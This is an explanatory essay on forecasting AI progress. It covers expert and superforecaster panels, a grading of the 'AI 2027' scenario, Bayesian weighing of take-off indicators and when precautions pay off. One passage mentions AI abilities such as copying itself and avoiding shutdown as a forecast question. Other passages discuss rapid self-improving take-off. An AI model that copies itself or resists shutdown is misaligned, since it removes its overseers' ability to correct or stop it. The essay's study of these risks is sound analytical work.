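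Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about catastrophes by 2100. A good record on next year's benchmarks therefore doesn't show whose view of the distant future is right.

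### The expert panel and its dates of 2050 and 2047

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The panel makes detailed predictions for the next few months and years as well as for the long term. Cotra said in the interview with Rob Wiblin, as summarised by Mogensen and Stockton, that checking such predictions later might be the most flexible forecasting tool available.

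Events have already overtaken some of the answers. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of the year. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. (METR has since introduced a new set of tasks, so whoever scores this question will have to decide which set counts.)

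The panel's most quoted forecast comes from the same survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) summarised in June. The forecast is for when a commercially available AI will beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, while costing no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

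Both dates assume that the milestone arrives before 2100, and the median estimate of that probability was 80%. The experts' conditional dates were 2039 for a 25% chance and 2065 for a 75% chance. Multiplying by 0.8 lowers the 25% chance by 2039 to about 20%, and the 50% chance by 2050 to about 40%. Interpolating between 2050 and 2065 puts the overall 50% date around 2057. This is a rough figure, because it combines the medians of separate answers.

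The question also asked when most panel members would agree that such an AI existed, which could be later than when it arrived. Questions about what other people will think are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP* after a blogger, titotal, explained an error in how it had presented the results of one such question.

The gap between 2050 and the AI Futures Project's 2027 comes partly from different definitions. A superhuman AI researcher might be no good at law or accounting, and its owner might not sell it. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone is close to the panel's, so most of the disagreement is real. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, six months before METR's report on Anthropic, and some members would presumably give earlier dates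 now.

### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored in October 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months, including some he had made as a LEAP panellist. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen within six months usually took six to 18 months.

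Todd's largest error was on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above most panellists, but AI reached 53% a year before that.

Todd gives two reasons for these misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read percentages too literally. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer.

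FrontierMath shows how much the second mistake can matter. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 34. Another year of the same growth in the odds would give 96%, close to what happened. However, OpenAI's o3 had already scored 24% in December 2024, and starting from there, the same method predicts only 60% for the end of 2026. The forecast depends heavily on the starting point, but both results are much closer to the actual score than 32%.

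Forecasts of mathematical discovery were worse. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, by Bazir, reports that in 2025 LEAP's experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or significantly help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, and 60% by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes. Todd had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to have new ideas.

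Revenue also grew faster than most people predicted. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd's figures. The size of the error could depend on how companies count sales through partners, but with five months of the year left, the forecast will probably still prove too low. Todd, by contrast, predicted $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of the year and now thinks that may have been too optimistic, though the outcome could still fall within his stated range.

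### The record of "AI 2027"

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI fully automates coding at the start of 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 had been about 65% as fast as forecast. In July 2026, with more data, they raised this estimate to about 75%.

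These averages combine predictions that differed widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. The average also depends on the weighting. Weighting each prediction equally, instead of each category of predictions, raises the original 65% to a mean of 75% or a median of 84%.

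In the scenario, automated coding arrived 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace it would take 32 months, until December 2027, and at 75% it would take 28 months, until August 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected even the 65% pace to be hard to sustain, because growth in computing power and staff would slow. The scenario described what they thought was the most likely single course of events, and their median dates were later, so falling behind it didn't in itself mean that they had forecast badly.

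Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) records that they and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic moved their forecasts later during 2025. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Both then moved their forecasts earlier. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their dates had changed little, but that better models and evidence had made them somewhat more confident.

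Less than three months later, they read METR's report on Anthropic as implying the 1.7-fold speed-up, which had a probability below 4% even in their most aggressive model. If the speed-up was really that large, the forecast's Brier score is at least 0.92, close to the worst possible. Such a speed-up would also put AI's effect on the pace of research five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario, though in February it had been behind.

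Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance should happen about once in 25 times, so one such event doesn't prove that a model is bad. It is also uncertain whether the event happened. If the overall speed-up was 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, AI's 80% share would amount to a speed-up of about 1.24-fold, and there would be little error to explain. But Lifland and colleagues treat the result as a failure of the model. They tested several explanations without reaching a firm conclusion, so nobody yet knows whether their revised forecasts have fixed the fault.

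### Forecasts that were too fast

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted for decades that accelerating technology will transform the economy. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, tests his claim, in a January 2001 essay, that the economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. If Kurzweil was right, American growth should have reached at least that rate from about 2002. Between then and 2024, it exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil also expected recessions to be shallow and short, but seven years after the essay the United States entered its deepest recession since the Great Depression.

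Computers did improve enormously in those years, but Kurzweil wrongly assumed that economic growth would follow. He later described slow productivity growth as a puzzle. His main explanation is that GDP leaves out most of the value of cheap or free digital products. In 1963 his university paid $3.1 million for a computer, and a smartphone hundreds of thousands of times more powerful now adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP. There is some truth in this, but others can't score a growth forecast if every growth figure can be explained away like this.

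Newer forecasts of economic growth can't be judged yet. FAI quotes Elon Musk as predicting double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, and an OpenAI employee known as Roon as expecting growth above 5% in 2027. FAI fitted a simple statistical model to quarterly data from the end of 2020 to 2025. A single quarter of 10% growth would fall far outside the model's 99% range and would be strong evidence that something had changed. A quarter of 5% growth would fall within the range, so Roon could be right without AI having changed the economy's trend.

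Bold predictions about AI have often failed too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions and marks only one as correct, the one about a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal. It marks as wrong the claims that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But the site picks "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be more extreme than most. Sceptics have also made prominent claims that turned out badly. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* notes that Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026.

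### Whether to expect faster progress than forecasters do

Many examples support adjusting every AI forecast toward faster progress, but most of them share a cause. Models began to improve faster in 2024, and people who expected the older, slower trend to return underestimated progress in mathematics, coding and time horizons at the same time. These misses are therefore closer to one large error than to dozens of small ones.

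Reviewing forecasts before their deadline also makes forecasters seem to underestimate progress more often than they do. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so a forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved too low by September but can't be proved too high until the year is over. This doesn't excuse a miss as large as 32% against 94%, but it probably skews the overall count.

The errors also vary with the kind of question. The 2025 survey covered both benchmarks and effects on the world:

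| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
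| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents were unusually optimistic about AI progress, and half of them expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030. Their forecasts were nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, so raising them all would have made some less accurate. Despite their optimism, they underestimated revenue by almost half. An out-of-date starting value may be part of the reason, but Epoch AI calculates that growth of two to three times a year from the correct figure would still have given at most $19.2 billion.

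AI use at work has also exceeded expectations, by a smaller margin. Todd reports that most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. They deserve little credit for this, because "no change" is usually a safe forecast for slow-moving statistics. Their success doesn't show that they know how long better AI will take to produce faster growth.

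How much to correct a forecast for a distant date such as 2050 depends on how much of the intervening time is needed for AI progress. The panel's median was 24 years away. If AI progress were the only obstacle and went twice as fast as the experts assumed, the date would move to 2038. But if they expected AI progress to take eight of the 24 years, and lower costs, reliability and commercial release to take the other 16, doubling the pace of AI progress would move it only to 2046. Experts who agree on next year's benchmark scores can still disagree by decades about how much time each part will take.

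### Whether forecasters have already corrected

A reader who adjusts a forecast towards faster progress after its author has already done so corrects the same error twice. Todd says he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. The LEAP panel has changed its forecasts less. On a ten-point scale of how much technologies change society, where 8 is comparable to electricity, the average expert's expectation for AI in 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months. The panel's time-horizon forecast from this spring also suggests that its members were still too cautious.

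The direction in which forecasters last revised their dates has not reliably predicted the direction of their next error. The medians in one large survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, yet a year later many researchers were still decades too late about mathematics. In 2025 it was common to move forecasts later. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought an eight-hour time horizon by that August was a serious possibility. He saw a much shorter one and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, Todd was the only forecaster to move his date earlier in 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

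When forecasters keep revising in the same direction, it suggests they are reacting too slowly to the evidence, but the reversals of 2025 and 2026 show that such a run can end quickly. It is still reasonable to expect somewhat faster progress than the median of a benchmark forecast that a broad panel made before the summer of 2026. There is much less reason to adjust the forecasts of specialists who moved their dates by years in November. The adjustment doesn't apply to economic growth, which Kurzweil overestimated.

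## Weighing signals that disagree

In late 2026, a capabilities index is rising about twice as fast as before, but national statistics show no clear break. An observer can weigh these signals by multiplying the odds of a take-off by each indicator's likelihood ratio. This is better than counting the indicators on each side, which would give an informal staff poll as much weight as METR's eleven weeks of work at Anthropic.

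### A worked example

An analyst might start with a 20% probability, or odds of 0.25, that a take-off began in 2026. The figures in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured the ratios it uses.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Faster growth of a capabilities index | 4 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Flat national statistics | 0.8 | 0.80 | 44% |
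| Higher real interest rates | 1.3 | 1.04 | 51% |
| Warnings from company insiders | 1.5 | 1.56 | 61% |

A ratio of 4 for the index could mean that such fast growth had an 80% chance in a take-off and a 20% chance otherwise. The 20% reflects that new training methods or more chips can also speed up progress. Flat economic statistics get 0.8, based on a guess that one take-off in five would have affected the economy by now. The rise in interest rates gets only 1.3, because government deficits probably explain most of it and better AI might lower rates. Insiders' warnings get 1.5, because insiders often announce rapid progress whether or not it is happening.

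### Counting the same evidence only once

Multiplying the ratios works only if each one allows for the evidence already counted. Anthropic's staff can see the company's index, and if it rises quickly, many of them will warn the public whatever the cause. So the ratio for their warnings should compare the chance of those warnings with and without a take-off, given that the index had already sped up. If we ignore the index, the two chances might be 90% and 60%, a ratio of 1.5. If we account for it, they might be 95% and 86%, a ratio of about 1.1, which lowers the final probability from 61% to 53%.

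Double counting can also make a take-off look less likely than it is. Someone who listed GDP, productivity and employment separately, with a ratio of 0.8 for each, would multiply the odds by 0.51 and get 42% instead of 53%. But all three are flat for much the same reason: AI has not yet changed most of the economy's work.

The right ratio also depends on what a reader had already taken into account. Mowshowitz thought everyone should already have raised their probability because of the AI companies' own statements. A reader who had done so should give METR's report a ratio closer to 1, while one who had ignored those statements can use the full 4.

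### Which guesses matter most

The next table starts from the corrected result of 53% and changes one guess at a time. The ranges are illustrative too.

| Guess | Range | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 5% to 50% | 19% to 82% |
| Ratio for the index | 1.5 to 10 | 30% to 74% |
| Ratio for flat statistics | 0.6 to 0.95 | 46% to 58% |
| Ratio for interest rates | 0.9 to 1.5 | 44% to 57% |
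| Ratio for insider warnings | 1 to 1.5 | 51% to 61% |

The starting probability matters most, because people disagree about it most. Raising it from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19, while the range for the index multiplies them by less than 7. With both at their low values the final probability is 8%, and with both at their high values it is 92%. Two people can therefore agree about every piece of evidence and still disagree strongly about whether a take-off has begun.

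The index is the next most important, and there are good reasons to give it a ratio below 4. More chips for experiments may explain part of Anthropic's acceleration, and Naam found that in real work at OpenAI and Google, AI manages much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. Someone persuaded by both points might choose a ratio of 2, which would lower the result to 36%.

The ratio also depends on the exact claim. Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but he later grew less comfortable with that position. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually think the obstacles come after AI research is automated, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields. METR's report contains no evidence about those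 obstacles.

That is correct, but the report still makes the whole sequence more likely. Suppose someone thinks automated AI research has a 30% chance of arriving soon and, if it does, a 20% chance of quickly leading to superintelligence. The chance of both is 6%. If METR's findings raise the first number to 60%, the chance of both doubles to 12%. A sceptic can therefore accept the report and still think superintelligence in 2027 is unlikely.

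### When flat statistics become strong evidence

National statistics almost always stay flat when no take-off is under way. If "almost always" is rounded up to "always", the ratio for flat statistics is simple:

likelihood ratio = 1 − chance that a take-off would have reached the statistics by now

That chance is small in the first year and grows as firms have more time to adopt AI. The following table gives illustrative chances for a take-off that began in 2026, with the rest of the evidence from the example unchanged.

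| Statistics still flat at the end of | Chance that a take-off would have shown | Ratio | Probability that a take-off began in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20% | 0.8 | 53% |
| 2027 | 35% | 0.65 | 48% |
| 2028 | 60% | 0.4 | 36% |
| 2029 | 80% | 0.2 | 22% |
| 2030 | 90% | 0.1 | 13% |

Each year's ratio replaces the one before it. Multiplying all five would count the flat statistics of 2026 five times and make a take-off look almost impossible. The table covers only a take-off that began in 2026. Flat statistics in 2030 would be much weaker evidence against one that began in 2029.

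Other indicators should move sooner. A rough timetable for a take-off that began inside AI companies in 2026 might be:

| Indicator | When it should have clearly moved | Why it might not move even in a take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of unreleased models | Early 2027 | Training runs still take months |
| Benchmarks and time horizons of public models | Late 2027 | Companies keep their best models to themselves |
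| AI companies' revenue per chip | End of 2027 | Companies use their chips for research instead |
| Hiring and productivity in the industries most exposed to AI | 2028 | Firms reorganise slowly |
| National productivity and GDP | 2029 or 2030 | Regulation, or a shortage of factories and power |
| Real interest rates | No particular date | Traders may expect a take-off early, late or never |

AI's fastest progress could come before the economic figures change. Chan and colleagues' central estimate is that if AI took over all AI research at the end of 2027, it would be improving ten times as fast as today by the middle of 2029. National statistics might still look ordinary then.

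People who expect AI to spread slowly will disagree with these dates. In his slides for the talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades", so flat statistics in 2030 would not surprise him. Someone who believes in a take-off but expects equally slow adoption could give it only a 40% chance of showing in the statistics by 2030, which would make the ratio 0.6 instead of 0.1. But someone who assumes such a long delay can't also claim to have predicted a productivity boom in 2028.

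### Probabilities, dashboards, alarms and other people's forecasts

Explicit probabilities, as in the worked example, let others see which guess produced the answer and make it possible to correct for repeated evidence. Later events can also show whether the forecaster was well calibrated, but small biases compound. If someone lists ten uninformative indicators but gives each a ratio of 1.2 because they expect a take-off, the odds rise about sixfold and a probability of 20% becomes 61%. This is less likely if they choose the ratios before seeing the data, or if someone with the opposite view chooses them.

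A dashboard such as Stanford's Transformation Tracker, which compares each series with its simulated history, needs no starting probability and treats every month's data the same way. But a percentile shows only how unusual a reading would be without a transformation. A count of "strong" indicators therefore gives equal weight to two readings in the top 5%, even if a take-off would produce one of them 80% of the time (a likelihood ratio of 16) and the other only 10% of the time (a ratio of 2).

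Sarma and colleagues instead rate common signals by how consistent and independent they are. They give high ratings to trends in computing power, capital investment and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. Continued gains from training larger models get a medium rating, and specific dates and economic forecasts get low ones. These ratings help a reader decide which figures to trust, but a trustworthy figure can still have a ratio close to 1. Computing power, for example, has grown quickly for years and would probably be doing so now with or without a take-off.

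With an alarm, people respond when an indicator crosses a threshold that they fixed in advance. The difficulty is choosing a threshold that is neither too sensitive nor too slow. Imagine an alarm that an ordinary quarter sets off 5% of the time and a quarter during a take-off sets off 60% of the time. Over three years without a take-off, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

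Requiring two alarms in a row cuts this to under 3%, if the quarters are independent. But it also raises the average wait in a take-off from five months to about 13. At twice its old pace, AI would progress as much in those extra eight months as it used to in 16.

People may also ignore an alarm when it sounds. Sarma and colleagues note that AI has passed professional exams and has saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, but none of these milestones alone led to a dramatic change in policy. They warn against "trip wires" that set off automatic responses, because the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. In their view, crossing a threshold should lead people to reassess their plans. This is more realistic, but it brings back some of the discretion that a fixed threshold was supposed to remove.

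The easiest method is to adopt the average forecast of a large panel, whose members may know things the reader does not. Averaging cancels their individual mistakes but not the ones they share. If the panellists' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of even thousands of forecasts is typically off by about 70% as much as a single member's. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which makes shared errors likely. Forecasts can also influence what they predict, because optimistic ones attract money and talent to AI.

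A panel's forecast works best as a starting probability, provided the reader knows what evidence it already includes. A reader could start from the dates the LEAP panel gave in spring 2026, adjust for the panel's different milestone, and then multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio for METR's later report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues had already read that report when they made their November forecast, so multiplying their odds by 4 for the report would count it twice.

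### Choosing questions that would change people's minds

A likelihood ratio measures how informative an answer is once it is known. When deciding what to watch, an observer also has to consider how likely each answer is. Information theory measures a person's uncertainty about a claim with probability *p* as

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

*H* is 1 at a probability of 50% and falls to 0 at certainty. The value of a question is how much its answer will reduce *H* on average.

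Someone who gives a take-off a 50% chance could watch whether the American economy grows by more than 10% in 2027. If that has a 2% chance in a take-off and a 0.01% chance otherwise, it is 200 times as likely in a take-off. But it will almost certainly not happen, so on average the answer removes only 1% of the person's uncertainty. They could instead watch whether Anthropic's index speeds up again. If that has a 70% chance in a take-off and a 20% chance otherwise, it is only 3.5 times as likely in a take-off, but on average the answer removes 19% of the uncertainty, which makes it about twenty times as useful to watch.

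The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such questions by interviewing three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk for *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). It asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and which earlier events with at least a 10% chance of happening would substantially change that estimate. The interviews produced 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or did not happen.

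McCaslin and colleagues scored each question as a percentage of the most information that any question could provide. They compared 13 of theirs with the ten AI questions that had drawn the most forecasters on two popular forecasting websites:

| Question | Source | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause deaths on a large scale, with an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or free movement? | Interviews | 3.55% |
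| How much revenue will deep learning earn? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Will researchers succeed at "superalignment"? | Websites | 0.28% |
| Will a computer pass a demanding Turing test? | Websites | 0.27% |
| Will machines match human intelligence? | Websites | 0.14% |

Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. For later dates they were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than any question from the websites.

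Those improvements are large, but the standard was low, because people on forecasting websites choose questions that interest them rather than ones that would change their minds about extinction. Even the best question provided only about a sixteenth of the possible information. The scores also rest on eight people's quick guesses about how they would react to events that might be decades away. The ranking is for extinction, and in a study of take-off, revenue would probably rank even higher than it did here and large-scale deaths lower.

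In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute also tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI took part over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried expert 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, but half of those who lowered their estimates attributed this to growing public and political attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

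The best question the two groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants' estimates implied that learning the answer would narrow a typical gap between the groups from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Questions about near-term economic effects and about progress in many of AI's abilities would narrow the gap even less. The researchers did not measure how far the answers to different questions depend on one another, so nobody can calculate the combined effect of several answers.

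The disagreement came mainly from what each group expected before any of this evidence arrived. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the sceptics' median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the worried experts' was 2045. Events before 2030 could do little to settle a disagreement of that kind.

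Researchers in other fields often fail to converge too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. One explanation, from *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, is that people who disagree often divide up the world differently, so a question central to one side may hardly feature in the other's thinking.

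### Where *AI 2027* and its critics expect different things

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people should think of AI as a technology that transforms society, like electricity or the internet, rather than as something like a separate species. The AI Futures Project disputed six of the essay's claims in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Future data could test some of these, such as the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly, but no indicator can settle the claim that people should not prepare for risks that are too distant.

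Members of both teams met at a two-day workshop in July 2025 to look for strong disagreements about the near future. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, to everyone's surprise, they found none. Both sides thought AI might saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that it might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also agreed that the world would probably look much the same in early 2029, and that AI would not yet be discovering new science independently.

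The AI proofs of autumn 2026 have arguably falsified the last of these predictions. Both sides made it, so its failure does little to show which is right about the long run. It favours whichever side thought such discoveries more likely, but neither gave a probability.

Their stated views suggest which observations would separate them:

| Observation | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* | Value for telling them apart |
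|---|---|---|---|
| AI saturates most current benchmarks by 2028 | Possible | Possible | Low |
| AI does nearly every research task that people can specify clearly | Expected | Expected | Low |
| Research then speeds up dramatically | Expected | Not expected | High |
| Once AI is as capable as top human experts, industries adopt it quickly | Expected | Not expected | High, but late |

Narayanan explained the second and third rows in September 2026, after Anthropic published figures on how much of its research AI leads. He warned against treating several steps as the same: delegating a task to AI, automating it, automating a whole process, faster progress, self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. He expects no sudden break even if AI can do every task in most office jobs, because people will still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He cites programming as a precedent, where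 many teams now have AI write almost all their code but ship software only moderately faster.

METR's later report directly addressed the step to faster progress. A doubled pace is more than a moderate improvement, so anyone who reasons as Narayanan does should give it some weight. But the report leaves open the last two steps, which the two sides disagree about most.

Both sides have also named events that would count against the normal-technology view. Kapoor and colleagues write that the view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if AI that can do virtually everything as well as top humans is developed and deployed within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself without people. These are fair tests, but the result of the first may come too late to help anyone prepare.

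An earlier test turned out to be too vague. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalls an interview in which Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. AI agents now do a great deal of office work but still make strange mistakes, so each side could claim that the result supports its view.

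In November 2025, the two teams said they were developing measures to distinguish their views. Changes in their forecasts have since made this easier. At the time, the *AI 2027* team's median dates for AI at the level of top humans were between 2030 and 2035, but the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If 2027 ends without one, and without a deliberate slowdown, that will count against the team's current model. It would be weaker evidence against a take-off in general, which could still come later.

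### Why a precaution can make sense at a low probability

Someone deciding whether to take a precaution needs to know its cost, *C*, and the loss it would prevent if a take-off is under way, *B*. If *p* is the probability of a take-off, the precaution is worth taking when

*p* > *C* ÷ *B*

Emergency plans that cost one-fiftieth of the loss they would prevent are worth making at any probability above 2%. A long halt to AI training might cost 60% of the loss it would prevent, so it would make sense only above 60%. In the worked example, correcting for repeated evidence lowered the probability from 61% to 53%, so the emergency plans would still be worth making but the halt would no longer make sense.

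Governments can do harm by preparing too little or too much for a rapid take-off. Sarma and colleagues warn that too little preparation could lead to dangerous abilities without safeguards, safety failures and chaotic regulation. Too much could burden start-ups more than large companies, hold back open-source software and discourage research whose loss nobody would notice. People tend to underrate these harms because they are spread out and hard to see. People can also use the possibility of catastrophe to justify almost any measure if nobody asks how much it would reduce the risk.

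Waiting for better evidence can also leave governments too little time to act. Chan and colleagues argue that AI would progress faster than normal policymaking during an intelligence explosion, so governments have to prepare plans beforehand and put them into effect as evidence emerges. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that governments can wait for job losses before paying larger benefits, but that the systems for paying them take years to build. It therefore makes sense to take cheap, reversible steps early and save expensive ones for when a take-off is more probable. Mowshowitz adds that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a take-off in 2027 would leave, or if it fails when a take-off comes later.

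None of this is a reason to report a higher probability. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a take-off is under way but reports 40% to be safe, and a manager raises that to 60% for the same reason. A minister who hears 60% might approve a measure that costs half the loss it would prevent, although at 20% it would do more harm than good. The minister can't undo the adjustments without knowing who made them. Nobody can fairly score the analyst's forecasts afterwards either. If no take-off follows, people may also ignore the next warning.

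Separating belief from action also helps people who disagree cooperate. One of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance. That is true of any precaution whose downsides are less than a hundredth as bad as the loss it would prevent, so both groups in the study could support it without agreeing on the risk. A precaution whose downsides are a tenth as bad as the loss is worth taking if the risk is 25%, but not if it is 1%.
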